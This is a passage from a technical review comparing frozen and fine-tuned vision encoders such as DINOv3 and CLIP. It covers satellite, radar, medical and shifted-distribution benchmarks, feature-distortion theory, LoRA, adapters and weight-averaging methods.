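The two datasets were still far apart in DINOv2's feature space. The Fréchet distance between them fell from 79.32 to 45.02 with LoRA, but a linear probe still identified each image's dataset with 100% accuracy. The distances are rough because they are based on very few fruit fly images, though a second set of 20 gave similar values. A large distance between datasets therefore need not hurt a head trained on both, though it could still hurt a head trained on only one.

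### Satellite and aerial images

Frozen DINOv3 handles satellite images well, even though they are taken from hundreds of kilometers up. Siméoni and colleagues tested it on GEO-Bench, a collection of six classification and six segmentation tasks such as finding solar panels and mapping crops. They also trained a second DINOv3 of the same size on 493 million satellite images. The table gives average scores in percent.

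| Encoder | During training | Input | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, web photographs | Frozen | Color image | 81.6 | 75.9 |
| DINOv3, satellite images | Frozen | Color image | 81.1 | 75.0 |
| Prithvi-v2, satellite images | Fine-tuned | All optical bands | 79.6 | 72.8 |
| DOFA, satellite images | Fine-tuned | All optical bands | 79.9 | 68.3 |

The web version beat both specialized encoders on average, even though they had more spectral bands and were adapted to each task. Its size helped, since it has more than ten times as many parameters. The specialized encoders did better on some tasks, such as identifying crop types in South Africa, where Prithvi-v2 scored 41.9 and DINOv3 scored 36.8, possibly because infrared bands help distinguish plants.

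The two DINOv3 models are the better test of the pretraining gap because they are the same size and have nearly the same training recipe. Satellite pretraining did not improve results on average. One reason may be a mismatch in resolution between the satellite images used for pretraining, which show 0.6 meters per pixel, and those in several GEO-Bench tasks, which show 10 meters or more per pixel.

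Satellite pretraining did help with measuring tree height. On a French dataset, the average error was 2.02 meters with the satellite version and 2.17 meters with the web version, using the same type of decoder. On test images unlike the decoder's training images, the errors were 3.2 and 3.6 meters.

Freezing itself seems to do little harm in aerial segmentation. In *GeoDINO* (2026), fully fine-tuning DINOv3-L instead of freezing it raises mIoU from 83.68 to 85.35 on a five-class task. Almost all of the improvement is in low vegetation, which rises from 76.4 to 84.9. The scores for roads, buildings, trees and cars each change by less than one point.

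One version of DINOv3 comes with a text encoder, so it can segment an image from class names, without labeled examples. In *DINO Soars*, Faulkenberry and Prasad (2026) found that it averaged only 28.8% mIoU on four aerial datasets. They added a module that refines how patches are matched to class names, and trained the system only on ordinary photographs. The average rose to 56.5%, so much of the initial failure can't have come from a lack of aerial training images. The system still confused crops with grass or bare ground, which a head trained on labeled fields might learn to separate.

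### Spectral, radar and thermal images

The GEO-Bench comparison mixed the effects of the encoder and the bands. *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) separated them better by running 100 encoders through the same software. With color images alone, general and specialized encoders did about equally well at classification. A linear probe on DINOv3 (ViT-L) averaged 75.0 on four satellite datasets, and the satellite version of DINOv3 had the best average, 75.8.

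When every encoder received all the bands, OlmoEarth, an encoder built for such data, reached 78.4, while DINOv3 fell to 69.7 despite the extra information. A network pretrained on three color channels has no learned weights for infrared, so Lehmann and colleagues reused its color weights for the extra channels, which blends different kinds of measurements. Of 53 general encoders, 49 did worse with all bands than with color alone. On a tree species dataset, untrained random filters scored 64.2 with all bands, ahead of DINOv3's 62.2.

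Leaving out the extra bands also lowers accuracy. In a flood-mapping test with LoRA, DINOv3 scored 76.3% mIoU from color images, while OlmoEarth scored 88.8% with all its bands. Water absorbs infrared light strongly, so much of this gap probably reflects the different bands each encoder received rather than how well DINOv3's features suit satellite images.

DINOv3 showed no obvious disadvantage on radar images, even though they have no color and a grainy texture. Fine-tuned with LoRA, it beat the best specialized encoder on three of five radar datasets and trailed by less than 1.5 points on the other two. Its largest lead was 70.3% to 62.5%, on a dataset that combines several sensors.

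These results are for adapted encoders, so they don't show how much freezing lowers accuracy on radar. Among 37 frozen encoders, DINOv3 had an average rank of 7.4 over 14 segmentation datasets, including the five radar sets. This tied it with the best-ranked specialized encoder among those also tested with LoRA. DINOv3 is therefore unlikely to have done far worse on radar than the other frozen encoders, though all of them could have done poorly.

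Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected light. *AnyThermal* (2026) adapts DINOv2 to thermal images using pairs of thermal and color images of the same scene. A frozen DINOv2 processes the color image, and a trainable copy learns to give the thermal image a similar CLS vector. *AnyThermal* leaves out one large dataset because poor visibility in many of its color images weakened the features the copy would have learned from. With small task heads, the adapted encoder did very well at thermal segmentation, depth estimation and place recognition. But it had already trained on thermal images, so these results don't show that an unadapted DINOv2 would do as well.

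### The main comparisons

In the table, "encoder" means that the two systems use different encoders with the same kind of head. The difference in their results may come from the pretraining images, the training method or the size of the network.

| Image type | Comparison | Result | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | DINOv2, frozen or fine-tuned, linear head | Recall 0.569 or 0.859 | Freezing |
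| Chest X-ray | Frozen DINOv3-L or BiomedCLIP | AUC 0.787 or 0.777 | Encoder |
| Chest X-ray (ChestX-ray14, 512 pixels) | Frozen full-size DINOv3 or best fine-tuned network | AUC 0.777 or 0.823 | Freezing, mixed with network size and design |
| CT | Frozen DINOv3-B or CT-CLIP | AUC 0.798 or 0.731 | Encoder, possibly mixed with the head |
| Tissue slides | Frozen DINOv3-S or UNI | AUC 0.840 or 0.965 | Encoder |
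| PET with CT, whole body | Frozen DINOv3-B or best specialist | Dice 14.5% or 62.5% | No single cause |
| Electron microscopy, neurons (CREMI-A) | Frozen DINOv3-L or best specialist | VOI 1.78 or 0.57 (lower is better) | No single cause |
| Electron microscopy, mitochondria (mouse) | DINOv3-L, frozen or with LoRA | IoU 0.717 or 0.838 | Freezing, as far as LoRA can undo it |
| Aerial photographs | DINOv3-L, frozen or fine-tuned | mIoU 83.7% or 85.4% | Freezing |
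| Satellite, GEO-Bench segmentation | Frozen DINOv3 from web or satellite images | 75.9 or 75.0 | Pretraining images |
| Satellite, tree height (France) | Frozen DINOv3 from web or satellite images | Error 2.17 m or 2.02 m | Pretraining images |
| Satellite, all bands | Frozen DINOv3 (ViT-L) or OlmoEarth | 69.7 or 78.4 | Encoder, including how it takes in extra bands |
| Radar, several sensors | DINOv3 (ViT-L) or best specialized encoder, both with LoRA | mIoU 70.3% or 62.5% | Encoder after adaptation |

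## Why fine-tuning is sometimes avoided

Fine-tuning beat freezing in most of the direct comparisons above, but most of those comparisons used test images from the same source as the training images. After a deployment shift, a fine-tuned system can be less accurate than a linear probe on the original encoder. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explained how this can happen and tested their explanation on ten shifts. They assume that the pretrained features suit the task, which may not be true when the pretraining gap is large. Developers also freeze encoders for practical reasons, such as cost.

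### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues analyzed a network with two linear layers. The encoder is a matrix B that turns an input x of d numbers into k features. The head is a vector v, and the prediction is vᵀBx. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds their labels, the training error is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖². Its gradient with respect to the encoder is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

Fine-tuning moves B in small steps against this gradient. If a direction u is absent from the training inputs, then Xu = 0 and the gradient times u is also zero, so training never changes Bu, the encoder's response to u. Training does change the encoder's response to directions in the training data, and Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion". It causes errors because the same head is applied to both the changed and the unchanged features.

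Suppose each image has two properties, a and b, and the correct output is 2a + 2b. The pretrained encoder computes a single feature, a + b. In the training images b is always 0, but both properties vary in the images the model is later used on. A linear probe only has to learn the scale, 2, so its output, 2(a + b), is correct for those images too.

During fine-tuning, the encoder's feature is B₁a + B₂b, and the head multiplies it by v. All three weights start at 1. The training images all have b = 0, so the output is correct on them when vB₁ = 2. Because v and B₁ start equal, their gradients are equal, and they rise together until both reach √2, about 1.41. B₂ has no gradient and stays at 1. The final output is 2a + 1.41b, which is correct on the training images but wrong whenever b is not zero.

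The table adds three variations, all assuming very small training steps.

| Method | v | B₁ | B₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2a + 2b |
| Fine-tuning from v = 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 2a + 1.41b |
| Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2a + 1.25b |
| Fine-tuning from v = 1, encoder learning rate 100 times lower | 1.97 | 1.01 | 1 | 2a + 1.97b |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2a + 2b |

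Stopping early doesn't help, because the weight on b always equals v, which climbs from 1 to 1.41 and is closest to the correct value of 2 at the end.

The last row shows the remedy that Kumar and colleagues recommend, often abbreviated LP-FT. The developer first trains the head with the encoder frozen, then unfreezes the encoder and continues training. In the example, the probe has already removed the error, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove the same for their linear model when the pretrained features are perfect, but in that case the probe alone is already right, so fine-tuning is unnecessary.

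### What the theorem assumes

The general result covers labels that follow y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x for some ideal head v⋆ and ideal encoder B⋆. The pretrained encoder is within a distance ε of the ideal one, and the training inputs leave some directions of the input space empty. At every moment of fine-tuning, the mean squared error L on shifted inputs then satisfies

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ].

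Here σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the shifted inputs' second-moment matrix E[xxᵀ], which is positive if those inputs cover every direction. θ is the largest angle between the directions the pretrained encoder responds to and the directions missing from the training data. φ measures how poorly the head's starting weights v₀ match the ideal weights v⋆, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|. The vector w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ holds the ideal weights on the raw input.

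When the features are good (ε near 0) and the head starts from random weights, the right side of the bound is positive, so fine-tuning must have some error. Under similar conditions, the probe's error approaches zero as ε does. When ε is large, the right side is negative, and the bound holds trivially because error is never negative.

A large pretraining gap can put a task in this second situation. For example, the encoder described earlier passes on only a, so no head can recover b from its output. If b varies in the training images, fine-tuning can raise the encoder's weight on b and reach 2a + 2b. If b were constant in training, fine-tuning couldn't learn it either.

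### Ten shifts in 2022

Kumar and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on ten with distribution shifts. They used a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and ResNet-50s for the rest. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Familiar test images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

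Fine-tuning was about 2 points better than the probe on familiar images and 7 points worse on shifted ones. The two-step method did best on both.

Most of the probe's 7-point average lead over fine-tuning comes from three of the ten shifts. These are DomainNet, where training used sketches and testing used photographs, paintings and clip art; ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions; and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. On the other seven shifts, the probe's lead averaged 1.2 points. Fine-tuning did better on the two test sets collected to resemble the training data, including CIFAR-10.1, where it scored 92.3% and the probe scored 82.7%.

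Kumar and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features in a test on animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones, a small difference in the predicted direction. Shifted photographs share many directions with the training photographs, so their features move too. The kind of distortion in the example may explain only part of the lost accuracy. The two-step method moved the features about one-twentieth as far.

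### Tests since 2025

In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-B/16 on the same four ImageNet shifts. Fine-tuning averaged about 48% on them in 2022 and the probe averaged 58%, but in the newer test both averaged 56.5%. The encoder and test sets were the same and the probe's result hardly changed, so a better training recipe is the likely cause of fine-tuning's gain of more than 8 points. Fine-tuning also scored 83.7% on familiar ImageNet images, compared with 77.0% for the probe.

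The two-step method, linear probing followed by fine-tuning, also showed no advantage when Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained on one DomainNet style at a time and tested on the others. It averaged 60.0%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 62.4% for the probe alone. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) also describes the two-step method as generally ineffective for vision transformers when labels are scarce.

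Freezing the encoder prevents feature distortion, but the head can still learn shortcuts. Without any training on DomainNet, CLIP scored 70.1% by matching each image to the class names, and all three methods did worse. The probe scored almost 8 points lower, even though its encoder was unchanged, so the loss must come from the head, which had learned to rely on properties of one style.

Other tests compare fine-tuned CLIP models with the original model instead of with a probe. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning on ImageNet substantially lowered accuracy under shift for every architecture tested. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) collects figures in which average accuracy on the four ImageNet shifts barely changed, from 59.5% to 59.1%, although accuracy fell by about 6 points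 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The size of the loss depends on how the developer fine-tunes.

Kumar and colleagues expected the probe's advantage over fine-tuning to grow as pretrained features improved. Frozen features have become more robust on photographs. With linear heads trained on ImageNet, Siméoni and colleagues found that DINOv3 beat DINOv2 by about 10 points on ImageNet-R and 13 on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions. This comparison included no fine-tuned encoders, so it doesn't show whether the probe's advantage grew.

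Fine-tuning can also make features less sensitive to a shift if its objective rewards this, as it did for the pathology encoders discussed earlier. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the benefit extended to five medical centers that had supplied no fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, groups in feature space matched medical centers with a score of 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and matched tissue types with a score of 0.67. The risk therefore comes from fitting the encoder's weights to labels from a narrow set of images, not from changing the weights in itself.

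### When the pretrained features are poor

The 2022 paper also reports a counterexample, in which the encoder was weaker and fine-tuning beat the probe under shift. On the animal photographs with a good encoder, MoCo-v2, the probe scored 82.2% under shift and fine-tuning scored 77.8%. When Kumar and colleagues instead used a version of the earlier MoCo-v1 that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning scored 71% and the probe scored 66%.

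Results on wildlife photographs follow the same pattern. The iWildCam dataset contains pictures from automatic cameras, and its shifted test set comes from cameras in new places. CLIP without further training scored 12.7 on iWildCam (F1, averaged over species), which Aminbeidokhti and colleagues take as a sign that the images are far from CLIP's pretraining data. The score is a rough measure of that distance, since CLIP may also be unfamiliar with the species names. At the new places, fine-tuning scored 36.4, the two-step method 31.8, and the probe 24.7. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) also finds that fine-tuning does best on hard datasets of this kind, while small add-on modules do slightly better where CLIP was already accurate.

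Frozen features can also fail almost completely. In *Now We Know?* (2026), which tests encoders built for satellite data, a linear head on the frozen TerraMind encoder scored 0.092 mIoU on sea ice mapping, close to random. On a flood-mapping dataset, the best frozen version scored slightly higher than its fine-tuned counterpart (0.894 versus 0.889). Both tasks use satellite images, so the kind of image alone doesn't determine whether frozen features are good enough.

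*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) models this situation as a task that needs m + 1 features, m of which were learned in pretraining. A linear probe can't learn the missing feature, so its error never falls below a certain level. Fine-tuning can learn it, and the number of examples needed grows with the input dimension d but not with m. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of md examples.

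When the encoder lacks a feature the task needs, the two-step method of training the head first and then fine-tuning only delays distortion. In the first step, the head learns weights that partly compensate for the missing feature. As the encoder starts to learn that feature during fine-tuning, those weights have to change again, and the pretrained features change with them. In an experiment with 20 pretrained features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, the two-step method ended with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning. Giving the encoder a much lower learning rate than the head let the network learn the new feature with almost no distortion. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so distortion can also reduce accuracy on familiar data when examples are limited.

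Even when a task's images differ widely from the pretraining images, fine-tuning isn't necessarily safe if the images change again at deployment. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift*, Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026) used DINOv3 (ViT-S) to recognize activities such as walking or falling from radar. The radar measures how fast parts of the body move toward or away from it, and a plot of those speeds over time serves as the image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

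| Test data | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, first dataset | 86.4 | 94.0 |
| Familiar, second dataset | 73.3 | 97.9 |
| Older people | 64.7 | 82.1 |
| Movement across the radar's line of sight | 38.2 | 81.4 |
| Different dataset and radar | 63.9 | 30.9 |

For the three shifted tests, Chelouche and colleagues fitted a new linear head to ten labeled examples per class from the new conditions. The low score in the last row therefore comes from the features, not an outdated head. Always guessing the most common activity would have scored 29.4%, so fine-tuning on one radar dataset left features that were almost useless on the other.

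The comparison has two weaknesses. The fine-tuned encoder had learned from all the labels from the original conditions, which probably helped it with older people and sideways movement, while the frozen system used none of them. The researchers also used one learning rate throughout, and a lower one might have prevented the collapse on the second radar. A method that trained only 3% of the parameters avoided both failures.

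### Few labels

A small training set is probably the most common reason to distrust full fine-tuning, because tens of millions of weights can fit accidental details of a few images. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, give an example from image forensics, where the task is to mark the altered pixels in a photograph. They put a small convolutional head on DINOv3 and adapted the encoder by full fine-tuning or LoRA, once with a large mixture of datasets and once with only 5,123 images from one source. The table gives average F1 scores, with LoRA at rank 64.

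| Encoder | LoRA, large mixture | Full, large mixture | LoRA, 5,123 images | Full, 5,123 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.221 |
| ViT-B | 0.780 | 0.726 | 0.613 | 0.110 |
| ViT-L | 0.837 | 0.826 | 0.774 | 0.681 |

Full fine-tuning was only slightly worse for the biggest encoder when trained on the large mixture, but performance dropped sharply for the two smaller encoders when trained on 5,123 images. Yu and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning overwriting the pretrained features.

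The learning rate is another possible cause. The forensics study reports a single rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴, for both methods. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both can easily favor LoRA. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026), a study of robot control, used a rate 300 times lower to keep encoder training stable, and every fine-tuned encoder beat its frozen version. LoRA wasn't always stable in the forensics study either. At rank 32, ViT-B scored only 0.350, less than the smaller ViT-S.

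The study also didn't test a frozen encoder, so it can't show that freezing would have been better. It is evidence against full fine-tuning with this recipe and favors LoRA as the alternative. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) kept DINOv3 frozen to avoid overfitting on 1,109 training photographs. A linear probe reached an F1 score of 0.891 on images from cameras that had supplied no training images. This shows that freezing can work well with few labels, but the study didn't include a fine-tuned DINOv3 for comparison.

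The number of labels fine-tuning needs depends on the task. Kumar and colleagues cite an older study that compared probes and fine-tuning on familiar images. Probes sometimes outperformed fine-tuning when the training set was very small, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class.

### Compute and stored features

Training a probe takes fewer computing resources than fine-tuning because the developer doesn't have to compute gradients for the encoder. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues measured the resources used in one training step on 16 images with ViT-B/16.

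| Method | Time per step | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 22.5 ms | 0.5 GB |
| LoRA | 77.6 ms | 2.3 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 70.4 ms | 3.2 GB |

LoRA saved memory but not time, since gradients still have to pass back through the encoder to reach the added matrices. It may therefore be practical for developers who are short of memory but not for those who are short of computing time.

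Almost all of the probe's computation in the table is the encoder's forward pass, about 0.6 trillion operations. If the encoder's features are stored, later training steps can skip that pass. Training a head with half a million weights on 16 stored vectors takes roughly 50 million operations, about 12,000 times fewer. *CanViT* (2026) uses stored DINOv3 CLS tokens to try many training settings on all of ImageNet. The resulting probes matched or exceeded the best accuracy Meta had reported for each of the five smaller DINOv3 transformers.

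Stored features can't be used with LoRA or full fine-tuning, because both change the features at every training step. They are more practical for heads that use only the CLS token than for heads that use every patch token. At 768 numbers per token, the CLS tokens of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take up about 4 GB, but storing all 196 patch tokens per image would take about 770 GB. Random crops and color changes are also harder to use with stored features, because each altered copy of an image needs its own pass through the encoder.

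Skipping fine-tuning to save resources can reduce accuracy. In a medical imaging test by Phuntsho and colleagues, linear probing used the fewest resources of the strategies compared and had the lowest AUC, 59.5%.

### One encoder for many tasks

A frozen encoder can serve many heads at once. A hospital that runs ten classifiers on every scan can store one frozen encoder and run it once per scan, instead of storing and running ten fully fine-tuned encoders. For similar reasons, *STRADAViT* (2026), a study of encoders for radio astronomy, treats linear probing as the relevant test when the encoder will be reused or labels are limited, although fine-tuning generally scored higher.

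An encoder fine-tuned for one task may also work badly for others. Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, fine-tuned a CLIP encoder on either satellite images or pet photographs, then tested whether it could still match CIFAR-100 images to their class names. CIFAR-100 accuracy was 60.2% before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, it averaged 11.3% when the encoder was trained on satellite images and 8.5% when it was trained on pet photographs. With LoRA, the averages were 45.1% and 58.0%, though at the lowest learning rate LoRA had barely learned the pet task.

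These figures probably overstate the loss of useful information, because the test requires the image features to stay aligned with CLIP's text features. A new head trained on CIFAR-100 might recover some of the accuracy. The loss also depends on the fine-tuning data. In results collected by Morelli and colleagues, fine-tuning on the much more varied ImageNet lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy only from 68.2% to 63.6%.

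LoRA solves the storage problem because each task adds only a small set of matrices to the shared encoder. However, the tasks can't share a forward pass, since each set of matrices produces different features. Training a single set on all ten tasks would let them share one, but adding an eleventh task could then change the results of the other ten.

### When the encoder has to stay the same

Some developers cannot change the encoder because the company that owns it offers it only through an online service that accepts images and returns feature vectors (embeddings). Without access to the weights or gradients, they cannot use LoRA or full fine-tuning. If the service returns only a summary vector, they also cannot use heads that read patch tokens, which were essential for finding small targets in the SigLIP experiment described earlier.

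Regulation can also discourage changes. A manufacturer that alters the software in a medical device has to show that the new version still works safely, and some changes need fresh approval from the regulator. Freezing the encoder doesn't remove this burden, because a new head can also change every diagnosis. The benefit is clearest when several products share an encoder, because retraining one product's head leaves the others unchanged, while changing the encoder means testing them all again. LoRA matrices used by only one product would also leave the others unchanged, so this isn't a reason to avoid LoRA.

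Finally, a developer may want fixed features because an explanation method depends on them. Morelli and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features, a network that describes each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of these entries correspond to recognizable visual concepts. On the original encoder, the dictionary left 22% of the variance in the features unexplained. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet, it left 128% unexplained, which is worse than using the average vector for every image. Only 19% of the dictionary entries active in the original model were still active. *DisParQ* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also damage explanations based on object parts, even when it raises accuracy.

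A developer could train a new dictionary after fine-tuning, but its entries might not correspond to the old ones. The developer could also fine-tune with a penalty for changing the features. Morelli and colleagues penalized the squared distance from the original features and reached 82.8% on ImageNet, while the old dictionary left only 23% of the variance unexplained. Even so, about a third of the active entries changed. LoRA changes the features too, and limiting the rank of its updates doesn't guarantee that an existing dictionary will still fit. The developer can therefore use LoRA only if small changes to the features are acceptable, and has to check the explanations again afterward.

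## What partial adaptation recovers

A developer who finds the frozen features too weak can avoid retraining the whole encoder by adding a few trainable weights, fine-tuning while keeping the encoder close to its original state, or continuing the encoder's pretraining on unlabeled images from the new domain.

### Small trainable additions

Apart from the scaling factor given earlier, LoRA changes the output of a layer with pretrained weights W from Wx to

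(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax).

If W is 768 × 768, then A is r × 768 and B is 768 × r, where the rank r is a small number that the developer chooses. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns them into a correction to the 768 outputs. With r = 8, A and B have 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 weights between them, compared with 589,824 in W. Adding a pair to each of the four attention matrices in each of ViT-B's 12 layers takes 48 pairs, which together have as many weights as W, or about 0.7% of the encoder.

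Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed the method for language models in *LoRA*. They start A at random values and B at zero, so BA = 0 and training begins from an exact copy of the pretrained network. If both matrices started at zero, their gradients would be zero and neither would ever change. After training, the developer can add BA to W once and store the sum, which makes the adapted encoder as fast as the original. Subtracting BA restores the original weights.

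LoRA can recover a lost feature even at a very low rank. Suppose W discards one property of its input, so that Wu = 0 for some direction u. With r = 1, setting A = uᵀ and B to any output direction makes the layer pass that property on. But the property has to reach the layer first, so LoRA can't restore detail lost when the developer shrank the image.

Low-rank updates can also distort features. If a direction u is absent from a layer's training inputs, full fine-tuning leaves that layer's response to u unchanged. With LoRA, the matrix A keeps its random initial response to u, but training changes the matrix B, so the layer's output for u changes arbitrarily. This effect may be small in practice, since training only 3% of DINOv3's parameters avoided the collapse in the radar test.

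Adapters are small networks inserted into the encoder's layers. Phuntsho and colleagues give the usual form as

h + Wᵤ f(W_d h),

where W_d shrinks the vector h to r numbers, f is a nonlinear function and Wᵤ restores the original length. With r = 8, an adapter has the same 12,288 weights as the LoRA pair. Because of f, the developer can't merge it into an existing matrix, so the encoder has extra steps to run. On the language model GPT-2, Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 21% to 30% for single short inputs, but only 2% to 3% for batches of 32 longer ones. A hospital that processes scans in large batches would therefore lose little time.

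In *Incentivizing DINOv3 Adaptation for Medical Vision Tasks via Feature Disentanglement*, He, Fu and Jin (2026) split an adapter for medical images into two streams and train one to collect patterns irrelevant to the task. Their adapter worked better than other small additions on three medical classification tasks.

Phuntsho and colleagues collected results suggesting that small additions to a frozen encoder can recover a lot of performance. In multi-organ segmentation with the first version of SAM, adding LoRA to the encoder raised the Dice score by 13.93 points compared with training only the decoder. In medical classification with few labels, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by up to 6 points of F1 while training less than 0.2% of the weights. This fits the image-forensics result, where LoRA also did much better on a small training set. On large chest X-ray collections, however, full fine-tuning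 did better than LoRA.

### How much of the gap comes from freezing

Phuntsho and colleagues also ran their own comparison on LUNA25, a dataset for telling malignant lung nodules from benign ones in CT scans. They used 6,163 three-dimensional patches and clinical data. Gradual unfreezing trains the last layers first and then adds earlier ones over time. Discriminative fine-tuning gives earlier layers lower learning rates.

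| Strategy | Weights in training at the end | Training time | Final training loss | Best validation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.13 million | 26 min | 0.305 | 0.595 |
| Discriminative fine-tuning | 46.3 million | 63 min | 0.048 | 0.826 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 46.3 million | 61 min | 0.142 | 0.875 |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.3 million | 73 min | 0.130 | 0.900 |

The probe's training loss was high, so overfitting doesn't explain its poor result. All four strategies used the same data, so freezing is the likely cause, although a head that reads more of the feature map might have narrowed the gap. The "linear" head has 131,329 weights, too many for a single layer that gives a yes-or-no answer from a feature vector of ordinary length. It probably has a hidden layer, which means it failed despite being more flexible than a truly linear head.

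Gradual unfreezing recovered 92% of the difference between linear probing and full fine-tuning. But by the end it was training almost the whole network, and it took 83% as long as full fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include LoRA or adapters, so it doesn't show whether a few added weights would have recovered as much.

The gap between a frozen probe and fine-tuning is harder to interpret in *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, for which a University of Florida team collected 2,619 scans from 788 patients. The frozen probe scored 0.605 at deciding whether each kidney was abnormal, and fine-tuning scored 0.840. The encoder, SuPreM, had learned to outline organs in 9,200 abdominal CT scans, so unfamiliar images probably don't explain the probe's low score.

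The main difficulty is that the fine-tuned network received another network's mask of the kidneys, cysts and tumors, while the probes probably didn't, since SuPreM presumably had no pretrained weights for reading a mask. The team also fine-tuned the encoder with other inputs, which helps to estimate the mask's effect. The AUCs below are averages over the left and right kidneys.

| Input to the fine-tuned network | AUC |
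|---|---|
| Whole scan | 0.63 |
| Cropped scan | 0.71 |
| Cropped scan and kidney outline | 0.84 |
| Cropped scan and full mask | 0.84 |

Freezing accounts for a gap of about 0.11 if the probes received cropped scans, but only about 0.02 if they received whole scans. It accounts for the full difference of 0.235 only if the probes also received the mask.

The heads were better matched, since both systems averaged the encoder's feature map into one vector and passed it to a simple classifier. Fine-tuning can still change the features so that averaging loses less useful information. The study is good evidence that the mask helps but weak evidence about how much freezing hurts.

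### Staying close to the original encoder

After full fine-tuning, a developer can average the new weights with the old ones:

θ = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁,

where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and t is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that runs as fast as either. The two sets of weights need a common starting point, because averaging separately trained networks usually produces a useless one. With LoRA, the formula reduces to W + tBA, so averaging only means shrinking the correction.

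WiSE-FT, a well-known version of this method, uses CLIP, which can classify images from class names before fine-tuning. An encoder trained without text first needs a classification head, which linear probing can train before fine-tuning begins.

Morelli and colleagues compare WiSE-FT with two methods that limit changes to the features instead of the weights. The simpler one is the squared-distance penalty described earlier. The other, their own SAE-FT, uses their sparse autoencoder to control what kind of change is allowed.

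The autoencoder's dictionary, D, stays fixed during fine-tuning, and s holds the strengths of the entries that describe a feature vector z. Every image passes through both the original encoder and the one being trained, and Δ denotes the change from the first to the second. One penalty, ‖Δz − DΔs‖², discourages feature changes that the dictionary can't express. Another penalizes entries that are active in the encoder being trained but inactive in the original.

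Since the number of active entries is fixed, the encoder has to adapt mostly by changing the strengths of entries it already used. In one example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. After SAE-FT, the "schooner" entry was still active, but the "pirate ship" entry was stronger and the model classified the image correctly. The classifier doesn't need the dictionary after training.

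The table gives CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy in percent, except for iWildCam, where it gives F1. For CIFAR-100, the encoder had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and CLIP's original class-name vectors served as the head.

| Method | ImageNet | Four ImageNet shifts | iWildCam, new places | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 11.0 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 35.6 | 63.6 |
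| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 69.6 |
| Squared-distance penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 34.7 | – |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 38.1 | 71.2 |

On the ImageNet shifts, all three methods gained more than 5 points over ordinary fine-tuning and ended within 0.2 points of each other. Most of the benefit therefore comes from limiting how much fine-tuning changes the encoder, whichever method is used, and Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary adds little accuracy. The dictionary keeps the features easier to interpret, however. After SAE-FT, 78% of the originally active entries were still active, compared with 67% with the simple penalty and 43% with WiSE-FT.

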